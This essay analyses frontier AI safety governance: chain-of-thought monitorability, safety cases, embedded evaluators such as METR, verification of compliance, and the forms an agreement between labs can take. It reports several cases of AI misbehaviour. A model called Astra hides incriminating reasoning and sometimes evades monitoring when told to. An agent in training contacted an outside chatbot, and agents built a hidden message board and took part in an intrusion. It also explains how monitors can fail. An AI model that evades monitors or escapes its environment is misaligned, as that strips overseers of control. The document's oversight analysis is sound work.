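OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor, usually another AI model, can predict important facts about a model's behaviour, such as whether it is deceiving someone or cheating. Monitorability improves with a smarter monitor and worsens when the model's reasoning is harder to follow.

OpenAI built 13 evaluations of three kinds. In some, researchers change one thing in the model's surroundings and check whether the monitor identifies that change as the reason the model acted differently. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify which one the model used. In the rest, researchers measure misbehaviour directly, such as cheating on a coding task, and check whether the monitor predicted it.

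The score multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 90 of 100 cheating attempts but flags 20 of 100 honest ones scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

OpenAI found that monitoring a model's chain of thought worked much better than monitoring only its actions and answers, and that models which reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. A smaller model that thinks for longer can roughly match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". A company held at a limit could accept the extra computing and still improve its products.

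### Why OpenAI would start with monitorability

Pachocki gave the reasoning in September, before Altman and Brockman tied the first threshold to monitoring. Developers have no satisfactory theory of how a model will behave in situations unlike its training, so Pachocki considers the ability to check alignment "arguably even more important" than the techniques for producing it. He expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress.

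Monitorability also seems to be linked to pretraining loss. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models with lower loss can do more reasoning without writing it out. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also make a model better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. Both abilities are imperfect signs of monitorability, but OpenAI concludes that models' chains of thought will become harder to monitor as the models become more intelligent. If so, a falling loss is a rough warning that monitoring will soon get weaker.

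Researchers from several rival labs had already agreed that the ability to monitor a model's reasoning was worth protecting. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper from July 2025, Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues wrote that systems that "think" in human language give people a chance to spot an intention to misbehave. They warned that this opportunity may be fragile and that monitoring will still miss some misbehaviour. They asked frontier developers to consider how their development decisions affect monitorability, and to invest in chain-of-thought monitoring alongside other safety methods.

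A little over a year later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which uses a "looped" design. It runs the same layers several times before producing each token, so it can do more of its work before any text appears. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed mainly by the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. A company asked only to "consider" monitorability can still choose an unreadable design. A shared threshold would require that company to stop at the limit until it found another way to monitor the model.

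A developer could also inspect the model's internal activity directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says Anthropic considers this urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now, they could support a developer's evidence of monitorability but could not replace a readable chain of thought.

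### Better behaved but harder to monitor

A model can become safer in one respect while becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But Astra was less likely to write anything incriminating in its chain of thought, and when testers told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

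A rule that each model must be at least as monitorable as the last would have stopped Astra, but a rule about behaviour would have allowed it. Astra's lower monitorability may also have made its behaviour look better, because a model that reveals less could be flagged less often without behaving any better. OpenAI's other tests also found Astra better at respecting security boundaries, so this probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. Still, evidence of good behaviour is weaker when monitoring gets worse, which is a good reason to settle the question of monitorability first.

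### How a safety case works

Safety cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It admits that matching the rigour of aviation and nuclear power will be hard because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

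A safety case starts with a claim about a particular system in a particular setting, such as that a model will not cause serious harm outside the company during a training run. The developer divides this claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each, and argues that together they are enough to establish the first.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot leave its training environment | Other strong models attacked the environment and failed to get out | The new model is more capable than the attackers |
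| Monitors will notice if it does | They caught 95 of 100 violations that testers had planted | Real violations are harder to spot than planted ones |
| The company will stop it in time | Staff halted the model quickly in timed drills | Staff hesitate in a real emergency |

The argument that connects these claims needs as much scrutiny as the evidence for them. If the model escapes in one run in 100 and the monitors miss 5% of escapes, an unnoticed escape happens in one run in 2,000. But a model clever enough to escape may also be harder to monitor. If the monitors miss half of all escapes, the figure rises to one in 200. A developer that tested its monitors only on models that never escaped would not know which figure was right.

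An AI agent's escape at OpenAI in September shows how one weak safeguard can matter. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system noticed within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. The incident is good evidence that a developer can notice an escape, but not that it can stop one in time.

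OpenAI has since built a central control system that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It also halts a job automatically when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. The automatic halt may matter more because it doesn't depend on someone giving an order.

### OpenAI's reviews before staff use and release

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. The model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

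| Move | What OpenAI requires first | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| From research to staff use | Tests of alignment and monitorability, and filters against cyber and biological misuse | The model can reach the internet, Slack, OpenAI's source code and its internal systems |
| From staff use to release | More alignment and safety tests, with outside testing for the most capable models | Many more people use the model, including some who want it to do harm |

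Before staff use a new model, OpenAI tests it for particular failures, such as getting round a security restriction, and replays records of past work with Codex to see how the model tends to behave. Before release, it also runs automated attacks on its most advanced models and reviews monitoring alerts from staff use. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company may stop training or withhold a model if the evidence is not good enough.

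OpenAI relies on different kinds of evidence at different stages. It says it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so at that stage it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. Staff then use the model outside the isolated environment, where preventing harm depends more on alignment. A safety case for training is therefore not enough for staff use, even if the model has not changed.

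These reviews would come too late for the limit OpenAI has proposed, which is on pretraining loss. A model would cross that limit before its reinforcement learning began, and well before anyone considered giving it to staff. To follow its own proposal, OpenAI would need another review before or during pretraining.

### Two labs at the same limit

Suppose labs A and B have both reached an agreed limit. The milestone for going further is a monitor that catches 95% of planted violations and correctly clears 98% of honest work.

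Lab A's monitor catches 98% of harmful actions and clears 99% of harmless ones, but the lab's staff took two hours to stop a model in the last drill. Lab B's monitor also clears 99% of harmless actions but catches only 60% of harmful ones. However, Lab B's model has rarely misbehaved in tests, and its isolated training environment has withstood months of attacks.

| Test | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
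| Monitorability milestone | May proceed | Must wait |
| Safety case | Must first show that it can stop a model in time | May be able to train further in isolation, but not to give the model to staff |
| Audit against the milestone | May proceed once the auditor confirms its figures | Must wait |
| Regulator's judgement | Depends on the regulator's powers and priorities | Depends on the regulator's powers and priorities |

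The milestone is the easiest test to apply, but it lets A continue despite a serious weakness. The safety case exposes that weakness and gives B credit for its isolation. The good record of B's model counts for little because B's monitor would have missed many of the violations. How demanding an audit is depends on its standard. If the auditor checked whether each lab had followed its own policy, B could pass by having a weak policy.

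A regulator could let B continue under conditions, or hold A back for reasons that neither lab's tests cover. It would need to act earlier than current law usually requires, because a limit on training needs a decision before the model is released or used internally. The risk process OpenAI set up to comply with Californian and European law covers models it has released, and internal use only in some cases.

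Letting A go ahead alone would reward it for investing in monitoring and give B a commercial reason to catch up. This is the competition on safety that Amodei hopes for. But B would also be tempted to overstate its evidence. If neither lab could go ahead until both had passed, B could gain by being slow, since its failure would hold A back.

### Objections and replies

Nobody has established what score is good enough, and monitors with the same score can differ in important ways. For example, two monitors could both score 0.891 on OpenAI's measure while checking a million tasks that include 100 violations. If one catches 99% of violations and clears 90% of honest work, it misses one violation and raises about 100,000 false alarms. If the other catches 90% and clears 99%, it misses ten violations and raises about 10,000 false alarms.

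Developers could set the required share of violations caught according to how much harm one missed violation could do, and separately set the permitted number of false alarms according to how many the company can investigate. They could also require each new model to be at least as monitorable as an agreed older one. That avoids choosing an absolute score, but it assumes that the older model was safe enough. OpenAI warns that each of its evaluations covers only one aspect of a model's reasoning and that models may recognise them as tests. Developers should therefore have to provide a safety case as well as a passing score.

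Another objection is that the developer judges its own case. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. All three belong to an organisation that loses money when it waits. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how OpenAI has begun to let outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, assess its alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Pachocki wants to go further, with auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforcing mandatory safety standards.

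A safety case makes outside judgement easier because a reviewer can challenge one step, as METR did with Anthropic's February report, without redoing all the work. But the objection stands until someone outside the company can refuse permission to cross the limit.

The hardest problem is that evidence from weaker models may not carry over to stronger ones. In December 2025 OpenAI reported, based on two training runs, that reinforcement learning at its current scale did not meaningfully reduce monitorability, but warned that larger runs might. Eleven months later it found that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling their chains of thought. Safety rules also become outdated quickly. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI considered its original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for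 systems that can hack autonomously.

Testing every new model afresh does not fully solve the problem, because a limit on training requires a decision before the stronger model exists, so the evidence must come from a weaker one. Pachocki proposes building up safety cases step by step as models become more capable. If the thresholds are close together, each decision depends on a short extrapolation, and the developer can check its prediction before asking to go further. Permission to cross a threshold should lapse if the new model is harder to monitor than the developer predicted. Small steps offer less protection if an ability appears suddenly and nobody has a test for it.

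## Checking that companies comply

A company that holds back because its rivals have promised to do the same needs a way to check that they are keeping their promise. In June 2026, Anthropic said it would slow down or pause only if other labs at or near the frontier verifiably did so too, as Tom's Hardware reports.

Suppose a company reports a pretraining loss of 0.78 and promises not to go below 0.75 until its monitors catch 95% of planted violations. Different tools can help outsiders check whether the loss is 0.78, whether the company keeps its promise, and whether a 95% catch rate would make a stronger model safe. A company could report its loss honestly and keep its promise but still be dangerous because it promised too little.

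| Tool | Is the reported number true? | Does the company keep its promise? | Is the promise enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Yes, if they see the raw data | Yes, while they have access | Partly, if they can publish their own view |
| Shared test sets | Yes, for test scores | Only if the promise concerns a score | No |
| Compute accounting | Yes, for chips and their use | Only if the promise limits compute | No |
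| Incident reports | Rarely | They reveal some breaches | They show where safeguards failed |
| Whistleblower protection | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes, if staff know of a danger the rules miss |

METR (2026) found an error in Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 but agreed with the company that the risk was very low. Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", so a reported result was wrong. METR also thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion because later evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model could not do the research in question.

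### What embedded evaluators would do

Embedded evaluators, who have nearly the same access as employees, would check a company's practices and report incidents. In the passage of the September plan that Karpf quotes, Amodei also wants them to help assess the alignment of finished models and of the training that produces them. He calls embedding them the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down.

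Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the access in more detail. Evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about how the company builds and releases it, and talk directly to staff, none of which is possible for someone who tests only the finished model. But Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

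Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In the United States, government examiners work at the largest banks all year, reading internal records and questioning managers.

| | Supervisor inside a bank | Embedded evaluator at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Why they are there | The law requires it | The company invited them |
| Confidential records | The agency can demand them | The company can decline a request |
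| Publication | The agency keeps most findings secret | The evaluator publishes, and the company can redact |
| If something is wrong | The agency can order changes and impose fines | The evaluator can say so publicly |

Embedded evaluators have little power except publicity, so they lose much more than bank supervisors would when a company redacts their evidence. Bank supervisors do not need to convince the public, because their agency can act on what they find.

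### What Anthropic has arranged

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

Accenture may not be fully independent of Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic pays for the work and that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said the money should come from a shared pool or from government, but neither source exists yet. Accenture is large enough to survive losing the contract, but the team doing the evaluation might be disbanded.

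On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which does not accept payment for its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment, desks and internal tools, but that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

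These terms are better than the earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to stop METR from publishing its 20 October review. Anthropic made no redactions, but the reviewers worked only from the company's own report.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio as an evaluator and says the company is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy there, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

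### How far rivals have followed

On the day Amodei's plan appeared, Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic, and it has partly done so. OpenAI has begun a first phase of embedded assessments with METR, Apollo Research and others. METR and Redwood Research also spent three weeks inside the company looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal agents, and found some in the version OpenAI used up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

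Google and Meta took part in an earlier pilot with METR, alongside Anthropic and OpenAI, but it lasted only from February to March 2026, whereas Amodei has continuing access in mind. METR says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, though a company deciding whether to trust a rival would want such a comparison. According to one reader, METR acknowledged in a footnote that companies could leave silently at any time and that it had held back unflattering claims to preserve working relationships. METR stood by its conclusions.

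The White House accord commits its six signatories to work with outside auditors or evaluators. A company could satisfy that while giving them much less access than an employee working in its offices has.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic is the most thorough outside check so far on a claim about automated research. It ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, starting before Amodei made his commitment, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for analysing data.

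*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of the internal data it received from Anthropic. The data included measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used in each, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one. METR also interviewed about 15 staff members. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR worked from records and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but the access was still better than METR had expected.

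For its main measurement, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the best scores rose before and after October 2025. It dated the unreleased models from the day most employees could use them, because a model can help with research long before the public hears of it.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
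|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The figure of 1.4 could have arisen because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before October 2025 could also have exaggerated the later increase. The team was not unanimous about the overall judgement, which applies only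 to clearly specified tasks.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. Taken literally, this means that if Anthropic is now moving twice as fast as before, it would be moving about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. METR calls this estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the answer.

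The interviews suggest how AI might have this effect. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and now they try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Researchers also described "signs of life" in more autonomous work, but METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

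Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling would require. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report. Progress depends on both training compute and better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve by more than twice the old rate for overall progress to double, perhaps 2 to 3 times once one allows for uncertainty. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' work and experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal weight,

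rate of finding methods ∝ √(researchers' work × compute for experiments)

so tripling the rate with the same compute requires nine times as much work. That gives a range of 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises it to about 10, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. This agrees with Cotra's answer, but both are uncertain. METR treated the polls, in which people voted with emoji, as very loose evidence, and Cotra's answer would change considerably if experiments were given a different weight.

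### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions. METR could say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The missing evidence included important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra notes that the redactions include METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI.

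Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning, and wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

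Anthropic's reason for withholding evidence makes sense if it believes the race is too fast, since publishing a recipe for faster research could make things worse. But a company could give the same reason to hide evidence that it had broken an agreement, and outsiders could not tell whether the reason was sincere. METR's table helps by showing which conclusions rest on withheld evidence. METR also freely published its highest-level conclusions about risk, which were unflattering to a company that was calling for a slower pace.

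Access also exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. Its public risk report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, but the private version added that the overall figure plausibly exceeded 2. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but a rival relying on it would have thought the company was further from its threshold than it was.

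### Proof without giving away secrets

Rivals want to know whether a company is under a limit, but the company does not want them to learn how it met that limit. A trusted evaluator can in principle see everything and publish only whether the company complies. How well this works depends on how much judgement that decision requires.

For a limit on pretraining loss, an evaluator could run an agreed test and announce that the model scored above 0.75. Rivals would learn almost nothing about the company's methods and would have little reason to doubt the result. A limit of twice the earlier rate of progress is much harder to check this way. METR's main estimate of 1.9 would pass, but its interval extends well above 2, and other reasonable methods give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. A company told only that its rival had passed would want to know which models the evaluator had counted and why, and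 Anthropic redacted those details.

Companies could reduce the problem by agreeing on the method before anyone sees the data. They would choose the tests, the models to cover, the baseline and what to do if the confidence interval includes the limit. The same evaluator could then apply the method at every company and publish the evidence a year later, when most of it would be less useful to competitors.

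An evaluator that works for several rivals has to keep each company's secrets from the others. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted levels, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they use codenames. Holding these secrets also makes an evaluator a target for theft. METR (2026) describes two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key for using public models in March, and tried but failed to reach internal data in May. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security.

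Evaluators disagree about what they should do first. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators confirm or refute and report on publicly. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' current claims are too vague to confirm or refute, and that no company's claims cover all the important questions. Cotra wants outside investigators to work like scientists, producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy what works, scientists outside the industry could join the debate, and everyone could tell a good evaluator from one that is too friendly to companies. Companies have tried sharing such evidence privately, but Cotra says this is very difficult in practice.

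Apollo's approach suits an agreement that already specifies a number, but Cotra's argument is more persuasive about what that number should be, because nobody can judge whether a promise is enough without knowing how well current safeguards work.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look. In early October 2026, news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cited reports that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

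OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. It did not say publicly what information was involved.

The researchers dispute this account. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety before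 its near-term corporate interests.

Both sides could be partly right. A researcher can have a good reason to talk to an evaluator and still share something that company rules forbid, and those rules can be too strict for the evaluator to do its work. OpenAI has a real interest in controlling what information leaves the company, and Anthropic's redactions show that it has the same interest. Outsiders cannot judge who is right without knowing what the researchers shared.

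The dismissals can affect other employees regardless of who is right about them. In their letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors in. An engineer who is unsure what the rules allow may now tell an evaluator less, or ask a manager first, which would alert the company to what the evaluator was looking for. A written rule could prevent much of this by stating what staff may tell an evaluator without permission and who decides in doubtful cases.

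### Test sets, chips, incidents and whistleblowers

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) observes that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", and that researchers have repeatedly found AI evaluations easy to game. If a third party ran the same secret tests on every company's models, no company could choose the tests that suited it or train for them in advance. In practice, however, the company will not hand over its model and the third party will not hand over its tests. An embedded evaluator could solve this by running the tests on the company's own machines.

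A company under a cap on loss would want a bad score, so if the test leaked, it could train its model to predict the leaked text poorly. To detect this, the third party could keep some text that it had never used. If a model's loss was 0.80 on the old text and 0.72 on fresh text of the same kind, the company would have to explain the difference.

Compute accounting compares the computing time a company had available with the time it reports using. A company with 100,000 chips has 16.8 million chip-hours available each week. If it reports using 9 million for capability research, 4.5 million for serving customers and 1.5 million for safety, then 1.8 million are unaccounted for. The chips may have been idle or broken, or the company may have trained something it did not declare. An auditor can check the totals against purchase records and electricity bills, but has to inspect individual jobs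 to tell safety research from capability research.

Anthropic has described compute as among the easiest inputs to verify. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the exercise partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The split that Anthropic published in September has therefore not been independently verified.

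Incident reports show how safeguards perform outside tests, but their number is hard to interpret because a company that monitors its models well will find more incidents than one that does not look. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* recommends asking whether training might be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment, which would make incidents rarer without making the model safer. Reports from victims are a useful check on a company's own monitoring. For example, Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm.

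Whistleblower protection helps employees disclose what a company leaves out of its reports. California's 2025 law on frontier AI forbids developers to retaliate against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to people in the company with the power to act. It does not give the same protection to employees who report to a private evaluator such as METR.

### Would it work without penalties?

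Karpf argues that bank supervisors are effective only because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose severe fines. Without similar government powers, he expects AI companies to capture their evaluators, and he compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse in 2001. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. He predicts that an evaluator with the same skills and a fifth of the salary will eventually apply for one, and that evaluators good enough to stay independent will be scarce.

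METR's own disclosures lend this some support. One member of the team assessing Anthropic had discussed a job there and received an offer, which they declined. A colleague without the conflict reviewed their work. METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Amodei responded in November by including embedded evaluators in his outline for legislation, so he no longer asks anyone to rely on invitations alone. METR's record is also better than Karpf's comparison suggests. In May it publicly disputed the reasoning in Anthropic's February report, and in November it said that the company had plausibly already crossed its own threshold. Arthur Andersen did not publish its doubts about Enron in this way. But METR could only publish its criticisms, and Anthropic was free to carry on.

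Penalties do not guarantee compliance either. Federal Reserve supervisors had found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in 2023, but were slow to make the bank fix them.

Even without a law, a company caught breaking an agreement would face a penalty, because its rivals would stop holding back. That may be enough if each company prefers to slow down when the others do, as in the game theory model called the Stag Hunt. Evaluators would then mainly reassure each company that the others were complying. The penalty would not deter a company that expected to win the race before its rivals could respond. To constrain such a company, evaluators would need the backing of someone with the power to stop a training run.

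## Forms an agreement can take and who should set its terms

An evaluator who finds that a company has passed an agreed limit must report it to the public, the company's rivals, a court or a government agency, depending on the form of the agreement. The table lists the forms from loosest to tightest.

| Form | Who decides the terms | What a breach costs | How a party leaves | Real example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
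| Parallel promises | Each company for itself | Reputation, and perhaps the rivals' restraint | It changes its own policy | OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators |
| Information sharing | The members | Other members share less | It resigns or stops sharing | The Frontier Model Forum's agreement of 2025 |
| Industry standard | A body that the industry runs | A poor rating, dearer insurance or expulsion | It resigns and loses the benefits of membership | The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations |
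| Contract | The companies that sign it | Damages or a court order | As the contract provides | Microsoft's 2025 agreement with OpenAI |
| Voluntary accord with government | Companies and officials | Criticism, and possibly official disfavour | It withdraws or quietly stops complying | The White House accord of 2026 |
| Statute | A legislature | Fines or court orders | It stops the regulated activity or moves out of reach | California's 2025 law on frontier AI |

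The order is only rough, because a law with a small fine can restrain a company less than a contract with a large penalty. California's law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which Anthropic takes in every twelve minutes or less at its second-quarter rate of revenue. The European Union's AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or about $1.4 billion at that rate of revenue.

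### Promises, standards and contracts

Companies can make parallel promises quickly because they don't have to negotiate. Altman promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators the same day Amodei proposed them. Matching promises may be enough if each company prefers to slow down when the other does. But either company can drop its promise at any time, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. A company that sells shares to the public has slightly less freedom, because investors can sue if its prospectus misdescribes its safety practices. This deters the company from lying about a promise, but not from openly abandoning it.

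Nuclear power offers the best precedent for an industry standard with some means of enforcement. American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, because another accident at any plant could have ruined them all. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other*. The institute inspects and grades plants. Executives learn one another's grades in private, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums.

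Frontier developers are in a similar position, since one company's accident could bring public anger and strict rules on all of them. But they lack the other things that made the nuclear institute effective. No insurer charges a careless developer more for covering a catastrophe. An operator that ignored the institute still had to answer to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but no American agency has the routine power over training runs that the commission has over reactors.

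A contract can make a promise legally binding without new legislation, and its terms can depend on a capability level. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built AGI, and that some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research would end once the panel did so. But the two companies were partners dividing up a business. No rival developers have signed a contract to limit their models, and competition law might forbid some contracts of that kind.

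The terms for leaving such a contract would matter as much as the penalty for breaking it. Suppose companies A and B agree to keep their models above a pretraining loss of 0.75. Company A quietly prepares the chips, data and methods for a better model, which the contract allows. If A can leave without notice, it can start training the next day, while B is still preparing. If A must give six months' notice and observe the limit until then, B has time to prepare too, and A gains much less by leaving first. The contract would need an exception for a company that catches its rival cheating, because otherwise that company would have to observe the limit for six more months while its rival broke it.

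### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry body for the safety of advanced models, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all six companies had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in their models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. The agreement did not include xAI, now SpaceXAI, because it was not a member.

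This kind of sharing could help with loss of control, because companies that train models in similar ways are likely to run into the same problems. If one developer discovered that its agents had built a hidden message board, the others would have reason to search their own systems. But companies can share only the discoveries they understand. OpenAI's leaders had not understood the significance of their agents' earlier message-board activity, so an agreement to report important discoveries would probably not have produced a warning before the attack on Hugging Face.

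In 2025 the Forum published technical reports on how its members test for dangerous capabilities, set thresholds and choose safeguards. The reports help companies compare their practices and could supply the definitions for a later standard, but they do not oblige all members to stop at the same point. A standard written by the Forum would also have the drawback that its members would be setting their own rules.

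### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Companies had already promised governments that they would stop under certain conditions. In May 2024, at a summit hosted by South Korea and Britain, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included the leading American developers and China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety policy before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to say at what point it would consider a severe risk intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that point.

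As written, these were 20 conditional limits, each set by the company it applied to. They spread the practice of writing safety policies, but METR's list of companies with such a policy, compiled after the Paris deadline, had 12 names. Eight of the 20 signatories were missing, including Zhipu AI and the French developer Mistral. xAI had only a draft in February 2025 and did not finish its policy until August.

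*Time* reported in August 2025 that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without publishing details of its safety tests at the time. Google maintained that it was keeping its promises. Nobody had the authority to decide who was right, so the dispute ended in the press without a ruling.

The promise to stop has also weakened. Anthropic loosened its own version in February 2026, but this may not have broken the Seoul commitments, because each signatory sets its own thresholds and can change them. A company may therefore always be able to truthfully claim that it is within its thresholds by changing them first.

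### The White House accord

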